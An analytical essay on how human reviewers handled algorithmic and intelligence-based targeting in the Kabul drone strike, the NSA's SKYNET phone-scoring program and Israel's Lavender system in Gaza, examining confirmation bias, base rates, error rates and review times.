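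- **Loading the car.** Analysts decided that a package held explosives because of its "careful handling and size", according to documents that the Times later obtained and that Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* quotes. The heavy objects in the boot were canisters of water for his family, as Khan, Aikins and colleagues (2021) found.
- **The route.** Analysts called it "erratic" and concluded that he was trying to avoid surveillance. He was doing errands.

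The missile hit the car at Ahmadi's family home and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The people watching the video were looking for a bomber. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, told reporters in November that a child was visible in it about two minutes before the launch, but only to someone looking for one.

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly in the strike. The published summary, the U.S. Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said found no violation of law and accepted that the people involved had sincerely thought the car was an imminent threat. He didn't fault the original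 intelligence. He told reporters, in remarks that Janes published, that the error lay in "the correlation of that intelligence to a specific house" and then to a car. Outsiders cannot check this because, as The Intercept (2021) pointed out, Said did not disclose the specific intelligence.

In January 2023 the Times published 66 partly redacted pages from a military investigation of the strike, which are the source of the explanations for the package and the route. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023), the pages also show that the military knew of civilian casualties by 2 a.m. the next day. The Pentagon did not officially acknowledge the deaths until mid-September.

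### How a suspicion becomes evidence for itself

Invented numbers can illustrate the flaw in the Kabul reasoning. Suppose that, when the car first appears, there is a 10% chance that the driver is a bomber, or odds of 1 to 9. Analysts then watch him visit a house, load something heavy and take a winding route, and they treat each action as three times as likely from a bomber as from an ordinary driver. The odds triple three times, to 27 to 9, and the probability rises to 75%.

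But an aid worker may be just as likely as a bomber to visit a colleague, carry water and drive around town. If so, none of the three observations favours either explanation, and the probability is still 10% after eight hours. Each action looked incriminating only because the analysts already suspected him. They interpreted what they saw in light of that suspicion, then counted the interpretation as new evidence for it. The comparison of coordinates before the Belgrade bombing was circular in much the same way, but in Kabul the circularity was in the analysts' own judgment, so there was no copied entry for anyone to find.

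Longer surveillance makes this worse, because each further hour of video contains more ordinary acts for a suspicious viewer to misread. Viewers will also feel better informed because they have seen so much.

Azmat Khan, the lead reporter on the Times investigation, found errors like those in Kabul in the military's own records of civilian deaths from other air strikes. A "man with a weapon" turned out to be unarmed, and a "heavy object" that someone was dragging into a building was a child. In WNYC's *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, she said confirmation bias was the leading reason for such mistakes. The records show how these errors happen but not how often, because they come from strikes in which civilians had reportedly died.

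### What more raw material would have changed

The commander who approved the strike in Uruzgan had a summary of the video. His team was searching a village and had detained 70 people for questioning, so he could hardly have watched three and a half hours of footage as well, and some of the people who did watch it understood it badly. A better summary would have helped him more than the footage. In two sentences over the radio, it would have told him that the analysts in Florida had seen children and thought the vehicles were leaving, and that the pilot disagreed. That would have given him two grounds for rejecting the target, the presence of civilians and the lack of an imminent threat. He also needed a working link to the lawyer who had already reached that view.

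In Kabul the strike cell already had the video, so another screen showing it would have added nothing. The useful facts were whose house it was, who employed the driver and what he usually did on a Sunday. The Times learned them from his colleagues and family. The file began with a house and a car, so it held no name for a reviewer to check against a face or an address. Other reviewers who had also heard that this was the bomber's car would probably have read the video as the first viewers did. Laboratory studies find that people defer in a similar way when the first opinion comes from a machine.

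The two strikes point to different remedies, though their failures overlapped. The drone crew in Uruzgan also misread what they saw because of what they expected, and Said found communication failures in Kabul. Passing on the analysts' own words and doubts helps when someone in the chain has noticed the problem. When nobody has, the reviewer needs information from a different source, or someone whose job is to argue that the target is innocent.

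The best defence of the strike cell is the danger it faced. A bomber had got through three days earlier, and dozens of people could have died if the cell had not struck a real car bomb. That danger justifies acting on weaker evidence than usual, but it does not make a water canister evidence of a bomb, and it gives no reason to stop looking for children.

After Uruzgan, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO force, reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and ordered new training with case studies and standard terminology, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). He also agreed with McHale that the term "military-aged male" should be dropped because it had come to imply hostility. After Kabul, Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations, and a review of how units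 check for civilians before a strike. The Pentagon later hired staff to prevent civilian harm but has since cut many of their posts.

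## SKYNET and the drone programme's target cards: scores and summaries before 2016

Nine years before people in Kabul chose which car to watch, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, was testing software to make that kind of choice. The programme, SKYNET, scored mobile phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled al-Qaeda couriers' phone use. Al-Qaeda's leaders used couriers to pass messages while in hiding, and the CIA found Osama bin Laden partly by tracking one courier's calls (The Intercept, 2015).

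Most public knowledge of the programme comes from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides from June 2012 that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about it.

### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

SKYNET used phone metadata, which records who called whom, when, and through which phone mast, but not what they said. Analysts scanned about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, that had appeared in Pakistan and stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan. Someone with two SIM cards has two selectors, so this is not a count of people.

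For each selector, the software calculated 80 features, such as how many masts the phone had used and how many calls it received a day. A second presentation with the same main title, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), lists other behaviour that analysts looked for: only receiving calls, frequently changing SIM card or handset, travelling overnight, and travelling on particular days of the week. One query looked for people who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and for whoever they called on arrival.

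The analysts first averaged the features of known couriers into a typical profile and ranked other phones by their distance from it. This worked badly because catching half of the couriers meant falsely flagging 20% of ordinary phones, which would be 11 million phones across the whole set.

They did far better with a random forest, which builds hundreds of decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and combines their answers into a score. Each tree sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone uses more than ten masts a day and whether it receives more calls than it makes. If 350 of 500 trees classify a phone as a courier's, it scores 0.7. This score can't be read as a 70% chance that the owner is a courier, because the slides don't show that anyone tested the scores as probabilities.

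The analysts tested the program on seven phones that belonged to known couriers and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, whose users they assumed were innocent. They trained it on six of the courier phones, scored the seventh, and repeated this until each of the seven had been scored. At a threshold that caught half of the couriers, the program also flagged 0.18% of the random phones.

The analysts then added more examples by searching NSA reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phone numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%. These examples were processed records, so the program was now trained partly on what earlier analysts had written about people.

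Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports criticism of the test that Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made to Ars Technica. He said the analysts' estimate was "completely bullshit" if they had trained and tested on the same records. The slides show that the analysts did hold back each courier, which partly answers his criticism. But they may still have used the same 100,000 ordinary phones for training and testing, which would make the false-alarm rate look too low.

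Ball's other objection, that seven cases are too few, is harder to answer. A threshold that catches half of them, three or four phones, might catch anything from about a fifth to four-fifths of couriers in general. The 0.008% figure is also uncertain, since it amounts to eight phones in 100,000.

The analysts' closing slide made the results look slightly better than they were. It lists the 0.008% beside a "mean reciprocal rank" of about 1/10, which is the average of one divided by each courier's position in the ranking. The 1/10 came from the earlier version of the program, while the version with 0.008% false alarms scored a worse 1/14. A few high rankings can also produce a good average even when the program does badly on the other cases. One courier in second place and another in fifth would produce 1/10 even if the other five ranked in the thousands.

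### Why a low error rate gives mostly wrong names

A false-alarm rate of 0.18% applied to 55 million phones flags about 99,000 phones by mistake, and a rate of 0.008% flags about 4,400. The number of people is probably somewhat lower, because some own several phones.

How many of the flagged phones belong to couriers depends on how many couriers there are, which the slides do not give. If *k* of the 55 million phones belong to couriers, the program catches half of them, and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then its precision is

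0.5*k* ÷ (0.5*k* + *f* × (55,000,000 − *k*)).

The table applies this to three invented values of *k*.

| Courier phones in Pakistan | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Even at the lower rate, most of the flagged phones are false alarms unless Pakistan has more than about 8,800 courier phones. Only one ordinary phone in 12,500 is wrongly flagged, but there are so many ordinary phones that these false alarms outnumber the flagged courier phones.

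The analysts looked at the 500 phones with the highest scores, a much stricter cut than the one that gives 99,000 people, and didn't propose to treat those 99,000 as terrorists. Of the 500 phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had chosen them for surveillance. A random 500 would have contained fewer than one on average. The score did find phones of the kind that interested the NSA, and the analysts concluded that they were on the right track.

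This is weaker evidence about couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Some of the 21 may also have been among the phones from old NSA reports that the analysts used for training, and nothing in the slides shows that they excluded those. The other 479 had no such support. The analysts wrote only that the result was "hopefully indicative" of how the program would do outside the test.

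The second presentation calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise travel reports, which showed a phone's route, its contacts, and how many of those contacts the NSA was already watching. Analysts could also list every phone present at a suspected meeting place. This gave them much more to work with than a score, which alone would have let them only move the threshold. The travel reports came from the same call records as the score, however, so they could confirm that a phone had gone from Peshawar to Lahore, but not explain why its owner went.

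### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The analysts thought it "probably" belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan. The slide includes his photograph, his terrorism watch list number and three labels: member of al-Qaeda, member of the Muslim Brotherhood, and "works for Al Jazeera".

Zaidan was Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. He had interviewed bin Laden more than once, and al-Qaeda had sent him taped messages to broadcast. He denied belonging to al-Qaeda or the Muslim Brotherhood. A reporter who travels between cities to meet militants leaves phone records much like a courier's. Nobody outside the NSA can check which of the 80 features raised his score, but his job, which the slide listed, is the obvious explanation.

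The label "member of al-Qaeda" probably did not come from SKYNET. The Intercept inferred from the watch-list number that the government already had a file on him. The NSA and the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies declined to explain the basis for it. An analyst who saw a high score next to an existing watch-list entry would naturally treat each as support for the other. If the entry also rested on his meetings with militants, both records were based on the same journalism, and their agreement confirmed as little as the matching coordinates in Belgrade did.

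Bin Laden's letters, which American forces had taken from his compound in 2011, contained better evidence about Zaidan. In August 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary but not to interfere in how he ran it. The Intercept read the letters as showing that al-Qaeda regarded Zaidan as a journalist it felt comfortable dealing with. The letters would have given a reviewer a specific reason to doubt the label.

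The letters also show why the NSA might have wanted to follow him. Bin Laden worried that the Americans could track Zaidan to a meeting, perhaps with a chip hidden in his belongings. A journalist's phone may be worth watching because of the people he meets, but that isn't evidence that he is one of them. Zaidan described the danger of being mistaken for a member in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015): "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you."

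### Did the scores lead to strikes?

In February 2016 Ars Technica argued that the flaws in SKYNET's test made its results unsound. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises the argument as meaning that most of the 2,500 to 4,000 people American drones had killed since 2004 might have been innocent. Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian, questioning whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose targets, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*.

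Robbins has the stronger argument. No published document traces a strike to a SKYNET score. The programme's analysts were still calling their findings "preliminary" in June 2012, so SKYNET can hardly account for strikes that began in 2004. The false-alarm figures count phones that a program would flag at a given threshold, and nobody has shown that the military acted on such a list, so the figures can't be used as a death toll.

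Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, claiming that SKYNET had put him on the government's "kill list". In 2018 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in *Zaidan v. Trump*. She accepted for the purposes of the ruling that SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist, but found that he had alleged no plausible link between that and the kill list. He had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had tried to kill. Her ruling concerned what Zaidan had alleged, and the government never had to disclose what it did with the scores.

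The suspicion also had some basis, since Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Just Security thought it most likely that such analysis was one of several sources used by the people choosing targets. In that case, any score a reviewer saw would have been a supporting line in a larger file.

The legal effect of a reviewer's doubt depends on which rules apply. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon's legal manual at the time rejected this presumption and had commanders decide in good faith on the information they had. A reviewer with only a score of 0.7 would have to refuse under the treaty, but the answer was less clear under the manual. Just Security also noted that belonging to a suspect network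 does not by itself make someone a lawful target, so even an accurate courier score would not settle whether a strike was lawful.

### What a target card held

The slide about Zaidan looked like the one-page summaries that American officials used to approve killings, though it was not a target nomination. Officials called these summaries "baseball cards", after the collectable cards with a player's picture and statistics. They became widely known in October 2015 through the "Drone Papers", a series in The Intercept based on classified documents from a whistleblower.

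The law professor Gregory McNeal had already described the cards in Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail*, with a mock-up. They varied by agency but were generally PowerPoint slides with:

- a colour photograph, height and weight;
- the person's rank, expertise, family ties and links to particular attacks;
- a map of where he operated, his daily habits, phone number and vehicle;
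- the specific intelligence behind the nomination, with an explanation of its source.

A card like this gives a reviewer far more to question than a score does. Someone who knows the man can dispute the photograph or the family ties, and a named source can turn out to be weak. Reviewers could also open the electronic target folder behind each card. McNeal acknowledged that they might not, because the card came at the end of a long process and they could assume that earlier checks had removed the doubtful cases, the same assumption that had let a wrong address through in Belgrade.

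The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* describes a May 2013 Pentagon slide that shows who received the card for targets in Yemen and Somalia. A task force of the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most secret raids and strikes, built the case with other intelligence agencies. The file then went to the regional command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defense secretary, the president's senior security advisers and then the president. His approval gave the task force 60 days to strike.

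The strike needed separate consent from the regional command, the American ambassador and the CIA's station chief, and the host government was also supposed to agree. Any of them could stop it. The Intercept concluded that President Obama approved each target but not each strike. Lawfare published a different reading of the papers, in which senior officials, including the president, approved every operation through a deliberate process that the military found burdensome. Both accounts describe far more review than SKYNET's critics feared. A separate Lawfare analysis put the average approval time at 79 days, or 58 by another calculation.

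### What the Pentagon found behind the cards

So these reviewers had time, and the most senior had clearance for anything they asked to see, but the intelligence itself was the problem. The documents came from a Pentagon study of surveillance in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, whose shorter version is the Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR) Task Force's *Small Footprint Operations 5/13* (2015). The task force found that identifying the right person was a "critical" problem because the military had too few aircraft and limited technology in the region. The military relied heavily on signals intelligence, much of it from foreign governments that might have had their own reasons for wanting someone dead. The Intercept's *Firing Blind* adds that limits on surveillance flights reduced the quality of the intercepts.

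The study describes a demanding rule for strikes, which required "near certainty" that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence, with no contradictory intelligence. Each part of the rule is weaker where collection is poor. An intercept and an informant's report count as two forms, but if both came from the same foreign service, they could share an error. The less the military collects, the less likely it is to find anything contradictory, so a reviewer who found no conflict in the folder could not know whether the case was strong or whether nobody had looked for contradictory evidence.

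The 60-day limit was meant to keep approvals from lasting indefinitely. A former senior special operations officer told The Intercept that it could also encourage a strike on thin evidence before the deadline, because analysts had to build the case again from the start when an approval expired.

The study gives no count of civilian deaths and no example of a mistaken killing caused by bad intelligence, so it can't show how often the cards were wrong. It was meant to make the case for better surveillance, which was a reason to stress the shortages. But it was written for colleagues, not the public, which makes its admissions about identification more credible.

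The cards also covered only part of the campaign. At the end of June 2012 the military had 16 approved targets in Yemen and four in Somalia. In 2011 and 2012, according to Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures cited by The Intercept, at least 54 American strikes and other attacks in Yemen killed at least 293 people, 55 of them civilians. The CIA, which had its own list, probably carried out some of these. In others the Americans may have targeted people they could not name, because in 2012 Obama had approved strikes in Yemen on unidentified people whose behaviour seemed to fit a terrorist plot. For those strikes reviewers had no card with a name, a photograph and a family history, so they had to judge the pattern of behaviour itself.

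## Lavender in Gaza: a score for each person and a review of seconds

Nobody has publicly traced a strike to a SKYNET score, but Israeli intelligence officers have described bombing people in Gaza because a similar program, Lavender, had scored them highly. The Israeli military used Lavender after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel. Abraham (2024) revealed the program in *‘Lavender’*, published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. The article relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to choose people as targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of their account.

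The Guardian published a parallel report, but +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it, according to Fortune (2024), so the two reports should count as one set of witnesses. Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people and drew on documents for *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, which was written for The Washington Post and also carried by the NZ Herald. Some of her sources may also have spoken to Abraham, but outsiders can't tell because most are anonymous.

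### From surveillance to a list

In Israel's earlier wars, according to Abraham, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army could kill at home even if civilians were there. For each one, an officer manually cross-checked the evidence of the commander's rank, found his address and phone number, and established when he was at home. This was feasible for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so the army now had to identify tens of thousands of people.

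Abraham's sources describe how Lavender supplied them:

1. Israel's surveillance systems collect information on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.
2. Programmers gave the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it learned which features they shared.
3. It looked for those features in everyone else and gave almost every resident a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
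4. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.
5. An officer reviewed the name.
6. Officers entered the names in tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when the person went home. The air force then bombed the house.

The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had given examples of such features in a book he published under a pen name. They include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book doesn't mention Lavender, but Dwoskin's sources listed nearly the same features for that system, plus being named in Hamas files.

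Two of these features, changing phones and changing addresses, stop being useful signs of militancy in a war. On 13 October Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours (Human Rights Watch, 2024). One of Abraham's sources said that Gazans changed phones constantly during the fighting, because they lost them or gave them to a friend or a wife. If Lavender still treated a new phone and a new address as suspicious, fleeing raised a person's rating. Neither investigation reports whether the programmers corrected for this.

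The training data was another source of error. Someone who had worked with the data scientists told Abraham that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to civil defence workers and to employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on a rescue worker's calls will pick out other people who make similar calls. The NSA had taken a similar risk when it trained SKYNET on phone numbers from its own old reports.

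The threshold also changed. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, his unit attacked people with lower ratings because superiors were shouting for more. He said 37,000 people were marked at the peak, and that the number varied constantly with the definition of an operative. When the definition was broad, Lavender put forward police officers and civil defence staff. The figure therefore counts people above the threshold when the list was longest, not those the army reviewed or bombed. The IDF deny that a kill list existed.

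One on-record source for the scoring is a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war, by an officer introduced as "Col. Yoav", who ran Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, and said his staff then set the threshold. He said the system had helped find Hamas missile squad commanders in May 2021, and stressed that people made the final decisions.

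### What the reviewer saw

The 20-second figure is B.'s description of his own practice: "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage." He reviewed dozens of people a day and checked only that each was a man. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake. Abraham's sources said the protocol required no other check before a strike on a junior militant's home, apart from an estimate of civilian harm. B. said that officers had checked more at first but stopped doing so once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time.

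The officers did not have to ask why the software had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence, though much of the evidence was probably available to them. B. remarked that it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one, which suggests that he was listening to a recording or a call, and so had some of the underlying intelligence. Dwoskin reports that an analyst could "double-click" to see the information behind a prediction, but she was describing Unit 8200's software in general, so this may not have been true for every officer who reviewed Lavender's names.

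A shortage of time probably doesn't explain such short reviews. At the 20 seconds each that B. reported, 50 reviews take about 17 minutes. He had other work to do, such as checking the expected civilian harm, but a queue of a few dozen names would not have forced him to spend only 20 seconds on each.

Dwoskin reports that the army's target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock early in the war, and that vetting one recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. The table shows how long it would take to review the whole list of 37,000 people at different speeds.

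| Time per review | All 37,000 reviews | Work for each of 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (B.'s figure) | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes (Dwoskin's shortest) | 1,850 hours | 6 hours |
| 20 minutes | 12,333 hours | 41 hours |
| 5 hours (Dwoskin's longest) | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

Only some of the 300 people vetted names, and those who did also handled buildings recommended by another program, the Gospel. But 100 people working eight-hour days could have spent 20 minutes on each name on Lavender's list and finished in about 15 days. The army would have bombed fewer houses in that time, and B. said his superiors were pressing for more.

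The claims concern only junior militants and a limited period. One officer who defended the practice said that checking was worth the time if the target was a senior commander. The army used Lavender only as an aid until about two weeks into the war, when it approved automatic use of the program's lists. By April 2024, the sources said, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure and partly because most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed.

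The officers disagree about the dates. One, E., said that the heavy bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and that the army stopped it mainly to save bombs. Another said the tracking programs didn't include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. If E. is right, this kind of bombing was nearly over when the approval came. Units may have worked differently, or an officer may have misremembered. We can't tell from the testimony how many 20-second reviews took place.

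### Which mistakes a check of sex can catch

Abraham's sources named the kinds of people Lavender marked by mistake. The table compares each kind with the check B. described. The last column is an inference about what a fuller review would have needed.

| Mistake | Does the check catch it? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A militant's wife now has his phone | Yes | A female voice |
| His son, his brother or another man has it | No | A comparison of voice or face with the militant's |
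| A man has the same name and nickname as a militant | No | His address, family or voice |
| A police officer or civil defence worker has similar calling patterns | No | His job, or what he says on the phone |
| A male relative is in frequent contact with a militant | No | What they talk about |
| A man has left Hamas | No | The date of the last evidence against him |

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had changed hands, and that the check missed these whenever the new owner was male. One source said that Lavender also marked some minors. Operatives were normally over 17, he said, "but that was not a condition". So a reviewer who heard a boy's voice would have had reason to doubt the target, but no rule would have required him to reject it.

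The check was still better than nothing because it removed some of the mistakes, though every man whom Lavender marked by mistake stayed on the list. If the army was right that the military wings have no women, the check wrongly rejected almost nobody. Suppose that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked and that a fifth of those were women, a share invented for the example. The check removes the 740 women and leaves the 2,960 men among 36,260 names, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.2%.

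Some units also checked faces. A soldier told Dwoskin that the IDF obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. This could catch the most common mistake, in which someone else, such as a brother, now carries the suspect's phone. It could not show that the suspect was a militant, because the picture came from the same database that listed him as one. The comparison of coordinates before the Belgrade bombing was circular in the same way. The soldier said that the matches seemed accurate, but that some colleagues worried that nobody was confirming that the men were still active members.

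### Where the 90% came from

Before the army approved the automatic use of Lavender, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The officers' statement that one marked person in ten was a mistake comes from this test. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people means about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

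A random sample is the right way to measure precision, and several hundred cases are enough for a rough figure. If the staff checked 300 names, the true precision was probably between about 86% and 93%, which would mean that Lavender wrongly marked between 2,400 and 5,000 people. This is far better evidence than the NSA's test of SKYNET on seven couriers.

The result also looks plausible beside SKYNET's. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, its false-alarm rate was about 0.16%, almost the same as the 0.18% of SKYNET's earlier version. In Pakistan, that rate would have produced a list made up almost entirely of mistakes, because couriers were so rare. Gaza had tens of thousands of militants in a much smaller population, so a program no better at sorting people could produce a list that was mostly right.

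The army concluded more from this figure than it supports. The figure applied to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample, and officers later lowered the threshold to get more names. If the ratings are informative, people with lower ratings are more likely to be mistakes. As a hypothetical example, if the sample came from a list of 20,000 names with 10% wrong, and a lower threshold added 17,000 names with 30% wrong, the longer list would contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19%. No one has reported that the army repeated the test after it moved the threshold.

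It is also unclear what counted as correct. Abraham describes the test as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the other 10% as people outside the military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the staff counted such people as correct, the share of marked people who were not fighters was higher than 10%.

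The test's reliability also depends on what the staff compared Lavender's answers with. If they consulted the same phone records and old lists of members, they would have repeated some of its mistakes and counted them as successes. The test could not show who would be carrying a phone three weeks later.

One intelligence officer defended the error rate. He told Abraham that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it", and that an army at war has to live with the mistakes. B. gave a better argument. He said that everyone there, himself included, had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Nobody has published an error rate for the old manual method, so he may be right that grieving officers would have chosen worse. But the army could have used both, with an officer reading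 the file after the software had marked the person.

The reviewer in the earlier worked example catches 60% of wrong targets and refuses 5% of sound ones. Applied to 37,000 names, that review would spare roughly 2,220 people whom Lavender marked by mistake and let 1,665 militants go. At 20 minutes a file, it would take about 12,100 more hours than B.'s method, or five and a half hours for each wrongly marked person spared. The mistakes also endangered other civilians, since two of Abraham's sources said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

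In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their analysis of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) argue that the system itself is at fault and violates the law of war. According to the officers, the army approved the list knowing roughly how many mistakes it contained. The share of mistakes still depended on people's later decisions about the threshold and how much a reviewer had to read.

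### The military's reply

The IDF told Abraham that the software only assists officers, that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate, and that the army weighs the expected civilian harm of each attack individually. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Fortune reported that the IDF also denied using AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. A military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, added that an intelligence officer and a field commander must separately approve each target. Schrader (2024), in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*, reported his remarks but questioned the distinction between a database of operatives and a list of targets, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target.

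The fullest statement is an article that the IDF (2024) published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. It rejects as "completely false" the reports that AI autonomously selects targets and that the army uses such tools for unlawful strikes. According to the IDF:

- Lavender is a general-purpose database that organises and connects existing information about members of armed groups in Gaza. Staff update it regularly and verify its data.
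- It is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. An entry in it cannot by itself justify treating someone as a target.
- A trained and authorised analyst always identifies the target, under a binding operating procedure, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it.
- An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing legal and other advice. The commander must assess the expected civilian harm of that particular strike and may not approve strikes by category.
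- The tools give analysts better access to relevant information and reduce the risk of errors.

The IDF also says that these tools draw on sources that analysts have "previously gathered, assessed, and categorized". An analyst who checks a Lavender entry may therefore find an earlier analyst's conclusion instead of the call or photograph behind it. RUSI argues that even if the tools only find correlations, as the IDF maintains, they still support decisions about targets, so analysts need to understand how they work.

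The rule against relying on Lavender alone sets a low minimum. If one more piece of information is enough, hearing a man's voice could satisfy the rule. The IDF's requirement of an "independent" assessment is stricter, and a 20-second check of someone's sex would not be independent in any ordinary sense of the word. In the article, the IDF does not mention ratings, thresholds or how long analysts spent on each person in October 2023.

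### Can both accounts be true?

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that the IDF's and the officers' accounts can mostly both be true. The IDF describes what the tools were for and how targeting should work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure after 7 October. A program that suggests names for analysts to investigate is harmless if enough analysts then investigate them, but not if officers approve the suggestions as they arrive. Elliott notes that the IDF has not explicitly denied the 20-second review. Lavender can also be a database and still hold a rating for each person. The IDF denies that Lavender selected targets without human approval, but the officers did not claim that it did. They said that a person approved each name without adding anything.

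The IDF's denial that it has software that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the lecture "Col. Yoav" gave in 2023. The lecture is the best evidence against the denial, because he was an officer responsible for the technology and had no controversy to answer at the time. Elliott's explanation assumes that good practice slipped, but according to Abraham's sources, the army examined a sample and then authorised officers to adopt the lists. If such an authorisation existed, staff haste cannot explain it, and it contradicts the IDF's statement that its regulations don't let software identify targets in place of people.

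Dwoskin's reporting supports a position between the IDF's account and B.'s. Two people familiar with the work told her that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the outset of the war. That supports the IDF's claim that it had a rule on corroboration, though one the army relaxed. A soldier told her that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male, which matches B.'s account. That person thought it reasonable to halve the work in a war, but said, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work." If these accounts are accurate, neither the IDF's rules nor B.'s 20-second reviews describe what every unit did throughout the war.

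Elliott also looks for evidence in the pace of the bombing. The air force says it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time and doubts that they could have reviewed targets properly at that speed. His estimate gives each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is short but about 50 times as long as B.'s review. Most of those strikes probably had little to do with automatic approval of Lavender's lists, which came more than a week later. The pace is evidence of haste in the first days of the war, but it reveals little about how officers reviewed Lavender's names.

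Cox, a former American military lawyer, replied to Elliott that armies do not need a lawyer to review every file, especially in a large war, and that articles built on unnamed sources deserve extreme caution. Both points are fair, but the first makes the analyst's check more important, because if no lawyer sees the file, nobody after the analyst may ask whether it describes the man correctly. As for the unnamed sources, Dwoskin notes that Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval, so named witnesses are unlikely to come forward. The authorisation, the results of the sample and the software's record of which files officers opened would settle much of the dispute, but the IDF's article contains none of them.

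The IDF's last safeguard is the commander's decision, which depends on what subordinates tell the commander. Former senior officials told Dwoskin that intelligence reports did not show senior commanders whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," one said, and he wasn't sure that the person who wrote the report knew the difference. Her article does not give dates for this practice, which may predate the war. If it continued during the war, a commander had no way to identify the names that rested on a rating and send them back for closer review.

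Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The record of reviews can't prove his charge about the campaign's purpose, but it fits the charge in one way, since an approved name looks the same on a list whether the officer spent five hours or 20 seconds on it.

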